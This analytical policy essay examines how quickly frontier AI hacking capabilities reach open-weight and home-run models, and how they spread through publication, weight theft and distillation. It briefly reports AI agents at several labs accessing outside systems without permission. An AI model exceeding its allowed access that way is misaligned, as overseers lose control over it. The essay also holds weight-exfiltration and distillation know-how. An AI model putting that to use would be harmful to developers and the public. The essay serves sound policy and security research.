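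For such capabilities, Pilz and colleagues go further and suggest that governments prepare ways to limit their development and spread, including moratoria on particular lines of research. *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, a shorter version for policymakers by Heim and Pilz, adds that it may be rational to "buy time" by limiting irresponsible actors' access to computing power. Leading developers could also agree to pause, but this works only while few others can train the same model. If a government waits for proof of harm before it builds these mechanisms, training may already be too cheap for them to work.

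## How long frontier capability takes to reach a home computer

The time available to prepare depends on how long frontier capability takes to reach home computers. Patching software can take months and developing a vaccine far longer, so a lag of four months calls for a different policy than a lag of two years.

There are two lags to measure. The open-weight lag is the time from a frontier model to the first open-weight model of any size that matches it. A company or criminal group with a rack of server chips can then use the capability privately. The home lag is the time from the frontier model to the first match that fits on a single gaming card, when almost anyone can do the same. The home lag is at least as long as the open-weight lag, because a model that people run at home is itself an open-weight model.

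### How to measure a lag

In yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the definition is a simple subtraction:

lag = D − T

D is the date an open-weight model came out, T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as well, and the lag is the time between them. Z.AI's GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one score. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model in June, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60, but the lag does not measure that gap in scores.

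The formula takes an open model and calculates how much earlier a closed model was as capable. Defenders need to know how long it will take an open model to match a closed model that has just come out. The two lags are the same if progress is steady. After a sudden jump at the frontier, though, an open model can be four months behind by the formula and still need much longer to match the new closed model.

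The lag between open and closed models also grows between open releases. Suppose a developer publishes an open model every six months, and each one matches the closed models of four months earlier. Just before the next release, the best open model is ten months behind. Someone who measures the lag that week will report a widening gap, even though nothing about the developer has changed.

### From the frontier to any open-weight model

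Epoch AI measures the lag on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. In October 2025 it found an average lag of 3 months, or about 7 points. In May 2026 it found a lag of 4 months, or 8 points, for models released since January.

The scores are too uncertain for a one-month change in the lag to mean much. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 153.5, which puts K2.6 about five months behind. But Epoch AI's uncertainty range for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. At the bottom of that range, K2.6 would be weaker than GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier, and at the top it would be about level with the best closed models of the same week. Some of this error probably affects all the models in the same direction, so the lag is less uncertain than these extremes suggest.

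In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag for hacking skills alone. It gave each model 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding flaws, ranging from ones that suit a technically minded novice to ones that usually need a specialist with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months before it.

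AISI also uses *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI considers this weaker evidence because there are only a few ranges, and they lack the defenders and alarms of a real company's network.

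Together these results give AISI's range of 4 to 7 months for the gap. AISI had found 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed on its tests.

Z.AI's next model, GLM-5.3, followed in August, and estimates of how far behind it was differed. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put it around four months behind leading American systems on cyber tasks. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October analysis for Epoch AI, used a version of the ECI built from cyber tests and found a gap of 6 to 7 months.

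| Published | Who measured | What they tested | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General index | 3 months on average |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General index | 4 months on average |
| June 2026 | yaroslavvb | General index (Artificial Analysis) | 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 |
| July 2026 | AISI | Short cyber tasks | 4 months for GLM-5.2 |
| July 2026 | AISI | Long simulated attacks | Almost 7 months for GLM-5.2 |
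| September 2026 | CAISI, as reported by The Straits Times | Cyber | About 4 months for GLM-5.3 |
| October 2026 | Barry | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 |

### The reports that the gap had widened

In November 2026, several news outlets reported that Chinese models, which include most of the leading open-weight models, were falling further behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the gap could reach nine months, compared with the three to six months Mozilla estimated for open-weight models in September. It also cites Epoch AI as putting GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5 "in intelligence".

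Epoch AI's October figure covers only cybersecurity, while its May figure of 4 months came from the general index, so comparing them does not show that the lag widened. AISI's July estimate of 4 to 7 months is a better comparison because it also used cyber tasks, and its range overlaps with Epoch AI's. The nine-month figure is a forecast of what might happen if developers of closed models manage to stop distillation.

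Tom's Hardware also cites the Artificial Analysis index, where Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. That is a big gap, but it is measured in points rather than months. Artificial Analysis had also just changed its method, which lowered the Chinese models' scores slightly, so comparing the June and November scores can't show whether the gap grew.

A wider gap is still plausible. Western developers released several strong models in the autumn, and the new American rule on remote computing may slow the next Chinese models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the organisation's work on the subject, also includes a September test in which models interpreted photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Open-weight models were about seven months behind on that test too. The test was new, with no earlier lag for comparison, so the result supports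 a long lag in one skill but doesn't show a trend.

### From the frontier to one gaming card

The best measurement of this lag is more than a year old. In August 2025, Epoch AI compared frontier models with open models small enough to run on one Nvidia RTX 5090. The largest of these open models had about 33 billion parameters, somewhat fewer than the roughly 40 billion that fit comfortably on the card at 4 bits per weight.

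Epoch AI used four measures. GPQA-Diamond consists of very hard science questions, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning across many subjects. The third measure was the Artificial Analysis index. The fourth was LMArena, where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and the votes produce a rating like a chess player's. Applying the subtraction formula to the best small models in Epoch AI's data gives these lags:

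| Measure | Best small model by August 2025 | First frontier model at that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | EXAONE 4.0 32B, 74% (July 2025) | o1, 75% (December 2024) | 7 months |
| MMLU-Pro | EXAONE 4.0 32B, 82% (July 2025) | o1, 84% (December 2024) | 7 months |
| Artificial Analysis index | Qwen3 30B, 53 (July 2025) | o3-mini, 55 (January 2025) | 6 months |
| LMArena | Qwen3 30B, 1,382 (July 2025) | o1, 1,398 (December 2024) | 8 months |

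Earlier small models took longer to catch up on some measures, and Epoch AI's overall result was a lag of 6 to 12 months. A home computer can therefore run a model that roughly matches last year's best AI, but only on the kinds of skill these four measures cover. None of them involves a long task that the model must carry out by itself.

Epoch AI's list of open-model research, which runs to late October 2026, includes no update to this measurement. The card's price of under $2,500 also dates from August 2025. The most recent figures for small models are scores that don't show how many months the models lag behind the frontier. In November, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini each scored 20 on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Tom's Hardware, against 65 for the best closed model. Converting a score of 20 into months would require running old frontier models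 on the current version of the index.

The lag also depends on what counts as a home computer. Tom's Hardware mentions new desktop machines for running AI locally, such as Nvidia's RTX Spark and AMD's AI Halo. If four Spark desktops really are enough to run GLM-5.2, then for an enthusiast willing to buy them, the home lag for such a model is the same as the lag between frontier and open-weight models.

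### Why the figures differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. In Epoch AI's data, Microsoft's phi-4, a small model from December 2024, was three months behind the frontier on science questions but at least 18 months behind in ordinary users' ratings. It scored 57.5% on the science test GPQA-Diamond, a level OpenAI's o1-mini had passed three months earlier. On LMArena, which ranks models by user votes, it scored 1,258, below GPT-4's rating of 1,275 from June 2023.

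GLM-5.3's performance varies similarly within one field. Z.AI says the model beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in real software, but it did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Developers choose which test results to emphasize when they announce a model.

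Tests also go out of date. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue against comparing models from different years on one fixed set of tests, because "every benchmark is a product of a particular era". The lag seems to vanish when a test is nearly solved, because all good models score close to 100%. If a test is new and very hard, weak models all score near zero, and small differences between them are mostly noise.

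**Models tuned to tests.** Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be somewhat longer than 6 to 12 months. A model can also score well because it remembers the code it is tested on. The security company Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code, and found that memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). A model that remembers the original code can spot a planted flaw by noticing what has changed, but this would not help it find an unknown flaw in a company's private software.

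Irregular saw closed models rely on memorized material too, so memorization inflates the scores of both open and closed models. It distorts the measured lag between them only if it raises one group's scores more than the other's.

A small model can store less knowledge than a large one, and shrinking a model seems to harm its methods of reasoning less than its recall of rare facts. This may partly explain why Qwen 3.8-27B scored 20 on the November index while the far larger Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, although both are recent open-weight models from Chinese companies. A hacker may need obscure knowledge, such as how one old version of a printer driver handles memory. A small model with internet access can look some of this up, so a test without internet access may make small models seem further behind than they would be in an attack.

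**Long tasks.** A small difference in reliability becomes a large one when a task has many steps. If failing any step means failing the whole task, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish 52% of runs with 32 steps, the number in AISI's range. At 95% per step, it will finish only 19%. Real models can often retry a step, so the difference is usually smaller, but this effect helps explain why GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and almost seven on the range.

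**Speed on one card.** AISI allows a model up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at a range. To write one token, a graphics card has to read all the active weights from its memory. The RTX 5090 can read about 1.8 terabytes a second, so a 40-billion-parameter model that takes up 20 GB can write at most

1,800 GB per second ÷ 20 GB = 90 tokens per second

At that speed, 100 million tokens would take about 13 days. The actual time would be shorter, because much of the total is text the model reads, which a card processes faster than text the model writes. A mixture-of-experts model would be faster still. Even so, a home user would wait days for one attempt, while a data centre can run hundreds at once. Benchmarks that report only whether a model eventually succeeds don't measure this difference.

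The delay before frontier capability reaches home computers may offer less protection than it seems, since attackers can rent computing power. AISI estimates that a run of 100 million tokens cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, against $85 for either version of Opus. Most attackers would use a home computer mainly for secrecy.

Two further biases work in opposite directions. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimates them slightly, which makes the lag look longer. But all these measurements count the lag from a closed model's public announcement, when the developer may already have had the model for months. They also leave out Anthropic's unreleased internal model from August. The lag behind what the leading companies have in their own data centres is therefore longer than any of these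 figures.

### Checking the lags against Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, which gives a date from which to test these lags. If AISI's figure of 4 to 7 months held, an open-weight model with similar hacking skills should have appeared between early August and early November 2026. If Epoch AI's figure of 6 to 12 months held for hacking, a model with similar skills that runs on one gaming graphics card should appear between October 2026 and April 2027.

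AISI did not make this forecast. It thought the 4-to-7-month figure could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the unusually large jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which both came out in April. This is therefore a fairly hard check.

Kimi K3, published in late July, did not match them. AISI and CAISI tested it together on ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web programs and tracks how far a model gets towards a working attack. CAISI reports that Kimi K3 scored 32%, higher than GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder.

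GLM-5.3 came much closer. Z.AI announced it on 14 August, just over four months after Mythos Preview. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced complete working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about ten successes, so a difference of six could easily be due to chance. These figures count only finished exploits, while the joint British and American test seems to have given credit for partial progress, so GLM-5.3's 12% does not show that it did worse than K3, which scored 32%.

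Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, wrote on behalf of Anthropic that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Anthropic is an interested party, but other testers also found large gains:

- Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).
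- Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes that Firefox's developers had published, but not yet sent to users, into working attacks. It succeeded for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.
- Irregular set it 13 attack scenarios with several stages, and it completed three at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

The last result, three out of 13, is also a reason for caution, because it suggests that GLM-5.3 is much less reliable at long attacks than at writing a single exploit. By comparison, The Straits Times notes that GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment by Irregular, although the tests were not identical and Astra is newer than Mythos Preview.

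CAISI and Epoch AI seem to disagree on this point, but the comparison depends on the date from which the months are counted. Four months before GLM-5.3's announcement was April, when Mythos Preview came out. Six to seven months before it was January or February, when the best closed models were clearly weaker. However, Mantell and Stewart (2026), writing in the Epoch AI newsletter *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October, describe the best open model as level with the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago", and counting back from that date gives March or April.

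The forecast did well for writing exploits, but the evidence for long, independent attacks is mixed. Anthropic altered GLM-5.3's weights in its tests, which shows that outsiders had them by 29 September at the latest, less than six months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If the count starts in February, when Anthropic began holding Mythos back, Z.AI needed about six months instead of four.

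If no open model had come close by November, that would have suggested that sudden jumps take longer to copy than steady progress does. It would not have refuted the 4-to-7-month range, which came from one institute's tests of two models and was bound to have exceptions.

In late November, it was still unclear whether the forecast for home computers would prove right. GLM-5.3 is too large for a single gaming card. Its base model has about 700 billion parameters, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), and would fill eleven gaming cards even at 4 bits per weight. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, combined two known flaws into a working attack in Anthropic's tests. Kumari reported that this took eight hours of computing, 20 minutes of a person's attention and $20.40. But the model started from public information about the flaws,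 which made the task easier than finding new ones.

Epoch AI's 2025 estimates give some reason to expect a home version later in the window rather than earlier. They put the best open models 3 months behind the frontier and models that run on a home computer 6 to 12 months behind, so a small open model followed a large one by roughly 3 to 9 months. Adding that to August 2026 gives November 2026 to May 2027. The calculation is crude because the two estimates come from different tests, neither of which measured hacking.

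If May 2027 passes without a known home version, there will be at least three possible explanations. Writing exploits may need more knowledge than a small model can hold, in which case the protection might last for years. Companies may have stopped publishing their best small models. Tom's Hardware notes that Alibaba did not release the weights of its new Qwen 4 and that Google had released no new open Gemma models since April. That protection would end as soon as one developer resumed publishing them. Or a home version may exist that nobody has tested for hacking, in which case the missed date would not be evidence of safety.

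### What would settle the matter

AISI or CAISI could measure the home lag directly. Testers would take each new open-weight model that fits on a 32 GB card, quantise it as a home user would, and remove its safeguards. They would run it on that card with a time limit of, say, one week per task. The tasks should be private, so that no model has memorised them, and should include short problems and long simulated attacks. Testers would give frontier models the same tasks at release, and developers would disclose when they first had each model working.

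Testers should report a forward lag, which is the time until the first home model does as well as a given frontier model, allowing for chance. They should calculate this for every frontier model, including those that no home model has matched yet, whose lag is "at least" the time so far. Leaving those out would count only the capabilities that spread quickly and make the average lag too short.

AISI already has most of what it needs for the short tasks. It has tracked frontier models' hacking skills since 2023, and it chose its 70 tasks so that it could compare new models with old ones. Five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, would use at most 875 million tokens. That would cost about $400 at the rate AISI estimates for GLM-5.2, which is many times larger than a home model.

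## Whether a capability stays with its first developer

A developer that never publishes its model's weights can still lose exclusive control of the model's capabilities. A thief may copy the weights, a competitor may train a model on the original model's answers, or another company may independently build an equally capable model and publish it. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 wrote exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview only four months after Anthropic announced Mythos, even though Anthropic had not published Mythos's weights. Whether the next gap can be longer depends on which of these ways the capability spreads.

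### Theft of the weights

A thief who copies a model avoids nearly all of its cost. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites a reported $78 million for training GPT-4, whereas generating a thousand tokens, about 750 words, cost less than half a cent.

Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. They listed 38 ways of getting at weights, including guessed passwords, bribed employees and armed break-ins, and estimated which attackers could use each of them. They then defined five security levels (SL), each of which includes the measures of the levels below it:

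| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try the same attack on everybody | Multi-factor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stored only on servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
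| SL4 | Most standard operations by intelligence agencies and leading state-sponsored groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; chips that protect the weights while in use; four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a network with no outside connection; eight layers |

The same government can appear at both top levels. RAND thinks the leading states can mount more than 100 standard operations a year but reserve their greatest efforts for a handful of targets.

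Strong security in one area does not make up for weak security in another. For example, good passwords do not help if a visitor can plug in a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full control of a computer.

Large models take longer to steal if the developer limits how fast data can leave its servers. A server that writes 5,000 tokens a second for customers sends out only about 20 kilobytes of text a second. If its hardware can send no more than that, a thief who controls the server needs about 2.4 years to extract a 1.5-terabyte model. But a thief who controls 100 such servers and takes a different piece from each needs only nine days. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would fail and obstruct honest work.

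The experts also disagreed about the top security levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no defence would seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) set out detailed requirements for reaching it, some of which differ greatly from current practice.

The leading companies seem to be at about the third level. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an analyst's newsletter article from mid-2026, calls their security "broadly equivalent" to SL3. It credits Anthropic with some progress towards SL4, such as blocking every program that isn't on an approved list.

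Anthropic's own security standard covers criminal groups, corporate spies, employees and state programmes that use untargeted methods, according to passages quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). It does not cover sophisticated insiders or states that use new methods of attack. Anthropic said in its August risk report that no frontier developer yet meets the higher standard needed to cover them, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document on rud.is. The admission is believable about Anthropic itself because it is awkward for the company, but Anthropic can't know its rivals' defences in detail. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that the company's policy nevertheless names SL4 in its recommendations to the industry.

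OpenAI said in August that it would do more to protect Astra's weights, particularly through encryption, SiliconANGLE reported. Some other developers have made no public commitments on weight security, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In 2026, AI agents at several laboratories accessed outside systems without permission, so a laboratory has to guard its weights against its own models as well as people.

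As of December 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights, according to the same international report. RAND counts one or two leaks of leading models, from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024, but in those cases someone who had legitimately received the files passed them on. The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that spies haven't stolen weights, because advanced intruders usually go unnoticed for years, according to RAND. Officials also told its researchers that most of the state attacks they knew of never became public.

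A stolen model would not necessarily end up on home computers. A government that stole Mythos 5 would have good reason to keep it secret, to preserve its advantage and to hide the break-in. Anyone who, like Amodei, worries most about authoritarian governments would consider such a theft very bad, but ordinary criminals would gain nothing from it unless the thieves sold or leaked the files.

Thieves can also take the methods used to build a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) considers these harder to contain than weights, because a researcher can give one away in a short conversation. A rival that learns a better training method can make faster progress, but still needs chips and data to use it. Protecting such methods from the most capable states could require isolated buildings, strict vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel,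 which would presumably make recruitment hard.

### Distillation

A competitor that cannot steal the weights can still buy the answers. It sends a large number of prompts to the stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the replies. It throws out the bad ones, for example by checking whether the code runs, and fine-tunes its own model, the student, on the rest. The fine-tuning reduces

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log P(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

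where N is the number of tokens in the teacher's answers and P is the probability that the student gives to each one. A token to which the student gave a 50% chance adds 0.69 to the sum, and one to which it gave 90% adds only 0.11. Training therefore makes the student more likely to write what the teacher wrote.

This works well for methods, such as how to divide a long programming task into steps or when to test a piece of code, but poorly for broad knowledge, which the student mostly has to get from its own pretraining. The student also can't imitate what the teacher doesn't show. If a filter stops the teacher from writing exploits, the competitor has no exploits to train the student on, though the student may still pick up the general programming skill needed to write them.

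In *Detecting and Preventing Distillation Attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Outsiders can't easily check these figures, because Anthropic holds the account records.

Anthropic also argues that models distilled in this way are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. This is plausible because a competitor can delete the refusals from its training set, and training on the teacher's answers does not copy the separate filters used with a hosted model.

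Even the congressional committees investigating Chinese developers accept that distillation can be legitimate, according to Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*. They object to fraudulent accounts, proxy networks and breaches of a company's terms.

DeepSeek has denied a similar charge about OpenAI's models. During *Nature*'s peer review of the company's 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek's researchers said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI. They acknowledged that the web pages used to train its base model would have included some AI-written text. They said this before Anthropic made its accusation.

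Anthropic summarises the reasoning of its public model Fable 5 and uses a smaller model to paraphrase the remarks Fable 5 writes between its actions, so a competitor sees the result but fewer of the steps. According to rud.is, Anthropic fine-tuned other models on real transcripts and found that these defences clearly reduced what those models learned about coding and hacking. The results for biology were mixed.

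This is better evidence than the number of accounts, because it measures the capability a student model gains rather than how much text it is trained on. It also suggests that ordinary use of a hosted model can pass on dangerous skills. Anthropic describes the defences as "not yet highly robust" against people who try to get around them.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and that independent measures placed it within one generation of the leading American models. Six days later Michael Kratsios, the White House's science director, said that Moonshot AI may have used a covert platform to distil American models on a large scale. He also said that it may have trained models on advanced systems it was not authorised to obtain, according to a statement from the House Committee on Homeland Security. If both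 charges are true, American chips and the outputs of American models both contributed to K3, and it would be hard to say which mattered more.

There are good reasons to doubt that distillation explains K3's capabilities, even if it helped. One is the small amount of data. If all 16 million exchanges Anthropic counted had gone to Moonshot AI, and each answer was 2,000 tokens long, they would total 32 billion tokens, or 0.16% of a 20-trillion-token training set. Moonshot AI may have collected more after February or from other companies, but K3's broad knowledge almost certainly came from sources other than distillation.

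The timing also casts doubt on the theory. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and switched it off three days later. Moonshot AI announced K3 five weeks after Fable 5's release, and within a day K3 had replaced Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched leaderboard for coding web pages, The Wire China reported. A model that only imitates another does not usually outperform it. Moonshot AI could have learned from older Claude models, but then it must have added a good deal of its own work.

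However, a small amount of data can matter a lot in the last stage of training. According to rud.is, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if as few as about 10,000 transcripts measurably improve the student model in a risky area such as coding, hacking or biology. Distillation could therefore have given K3 some of its skill at long programming tasks without much of its knowledge.

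A similar doubt applies to GLM-5.3. Anthropic had given only about 200 organisations access to Mythos Preview, so Z.AI could hardly have copied its exploits in bulk. If distillation helped Z.AI reach GLM-5.3's level, the company probably distilled weaker models that anyone could use.

### Which developers the rules cover

Anthropic could have followed every American rule perfectly and Z.AI would still have published GLM-5.3. A rule binds only the developers under it, and the main ones differ greatly in whom they cover:

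| Rule | Who is covered | Treatment of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market | Covered in full above the threshold |
| White House review, August 2026 | Developers of the strongest closed models, voluntarily | Reportedly excluded |
| Commerce Department directive, 12 June 2026 | Anthropic, for two models | Not affected |
| US export control on weights, January 2025 | Exporters of the largest closed models | Exempt once published |

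The European Union's AI Act comes closest to covering every developer, since it applies regardless of where the developer is based. It exempts developers of free and open-source models from some paperwork, such as technical documentation for the regulator, but not if the model exceeds the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. Developers of models above that threshold have the same extra duties whether or not they publish the weights. These include protecting the model against cyberattack, which achieves little if the developer is about to publish the weights.

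K3 is probably above the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. With 104 billion activated parameters, it would reach that figure after about 16 trillion tokens of training text, a normal amount for a large model. The European Commission can fine a developer that breaks the rules and order it to withdraw a model from the European market. But the order would not remove copies that people already had, and the fine might not deter a Chinese company with few European customers.

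The White House's voluntary review excludes open models, at least for now, people familiar with it told CNN in August 2026. The excluded models include Chinese ones, over which Washington has the least influence by other means.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, wants the review to include open models and the government to ban those that fail. One objection, which Amodei also raises, is that a ban would stop only law-abiding users. MacCarthy answers that people generally get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers at Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. A banned model would still exist, but it would be about as awkward to obtain as stolen credit cards.

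MacCarthy has a good point about models the size of K3, which few people can run without renting servers. His argument is much weaker for a model that fits on a gaming card, since people can pass it around without using companies that rent out servers. He accepts that American law cannot easily reach foreign data centres, and he would use access to the American market to bargain for China's cooperation.

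### The June directive

MacCarthy calls the White House review "voluntary in name only", because a company that refused might face export controls. The Commerce Department had recently imposed such controls on Anthropic, telling the company on 12 June that it needed a licence to export Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, as Khawam recounts.

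Commerce did this with an "is informed" letter, according to an essay for the Harvard Law Review. Such a letter imposes a licence requirement on a particular company without a new general rule. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) calls this use of export law novel, because Commerce had not previously treated access to a model as an export. When someone in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the weights stay in the data centre and only text crosses the border.

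Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, writes in Lawfare that it is far from clear whether this counts as an export. The government could instead argue that some answers, such as information needed to carry out a cyberattack, are themselves controlled technology. But whether that would justify a ban on all foreign use depends on how well Anthropic's filters block such answers.

The government later removed the controls. NCUSCR's *Open or closed* notes that Z.AI and Moonshot AI had released very capable open models at almost the same time as the directive. The government had tightened its control over two models whose weights had never left Anthropic, and many customers moved to a Chinese model that the government could not withdraw.

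Another Lawfare article argues that denying others access to preserve a lead may end it sooner. Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2% of the traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 and roughly 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. The directive can explain only a small part of that rise, much of which came before June. Price is probably more important, since American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token.

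American export law has also treated published model weights more leniently. The control on weights that the Commerce Department created in January 2025 and removed in November 2026 covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it exempted any weights that a developer had "published", as Gomes notes. A company would therefore generally have needed a licence to send such a file to one customer in Brazil, but not to post it for the whole world. The exemption had some logic, because a licence can't control who receives something that is already public, but it put the least supervision on the kind of release that spreads furthest.

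### Responses in Washington and Beijing

On 20 November the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees' chairmen write in the foreword that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in critical areas such as cybersecurity, and give GLM-5.3 as the example.

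The committees make 12 recommendations. They recommend banning Chinese models from federal systems and contracts and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that the committees also want a national programme for American open-weight models, with public computing power and "lawful access" to American frontier models for training. That access sounds like authorised distillation.

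In *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, Uren (2026) supports building an American alternative to Chinese models but finds the committees' report vague about the dangers of those models. The committees warn that ordinary security tests might miss problems, but he thinks this is true of any AI system.

Most of the report's restrictions fall on American buyers, which also limits their use for containing dangerous capabilities. A federal ban might protect an agency from a hidden fault in a Chinese model such as GLM-5.3, but it would not stop a criminal from downloading the model. The American open-weight programme could even increase the spread of dangerous capabilities if its models were good enough to compete.

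A disclosure plan reported in November would do just as little for containment. The Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies such as Airbnb publicly disclose their use of Chinese models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The report relied on three unnamed sources, and it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support. Officials had threatened sanctions over distillation but had not yet punished any Chinese AI company.

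The Chinese government could close this route more effectively than the US government, because most of the leading open-weight developers are in China. So far it has mostly encouraged them. According to The Wire China, President Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai on 17 July to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", though he also warned about AI's advance in the same speech. The government has reportedly considered limiting foreign downloads, but the limits are still some way from becoming a rule.

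Chinese companies may restrict access first for commercial reasons. Alibaba has already kept the weights of Qwen 4 private, and the House committees note that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

### Which route shortens containment most

So far, other developers have probably shortened containment most by publishing their own models. GLM-5.3 is a documented case, whereas nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model. Distillation mainly helps a rival build a model worth publishing. It does not by itself put a capability on everyone's computer, because the rival can keep the new model private.

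Distillation may save open-weight developers roughly two to five months. Tom's Hardware reported that the gap could be nine months without distillation, while AISI found a gap of four to seven months for hacking. The estimate is crude because it compares a forecast about Chinese models with tests of a few open ones.

Theft could become more important if the other routes closed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 2% chance each month that someone steals and leaks a model. If a rival will publish an equal model after four months anyway, the risk of theft shortens the expected period of containment by less than a week. If governments stopped rivals from publishing for four years, the chance of a leak in that time would be 1 − 0.98⁴⁸, or about 62%. The monthly risk might also rise, since Anthropic expects theft to become more attractive as other ways of getting a model's abilities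 become harder, according to rud.is. A long period of containment would therefore require much better security than a short one.

A developer may never find evidence that its model's weights were stolen. If the thieves published the weights, the developer could recognise them by comparing them with its own copy, but a government that used them in secret would leave much less evidence.

The effect of distillation is easier to test, because Anthropic's defences seem to protect some skills better than others. If distillation has been important, the next Chinese models should fall further behind in coding and hacking, where the defences worked, than in biology, where the results were mixed. A shortage of chips should slow progress in all three, so comparing them would help separate the effect of distillation from that of the shortage. The test works only if other closed developers use similar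 defences, since a competitor could otherwise distil their models instead.

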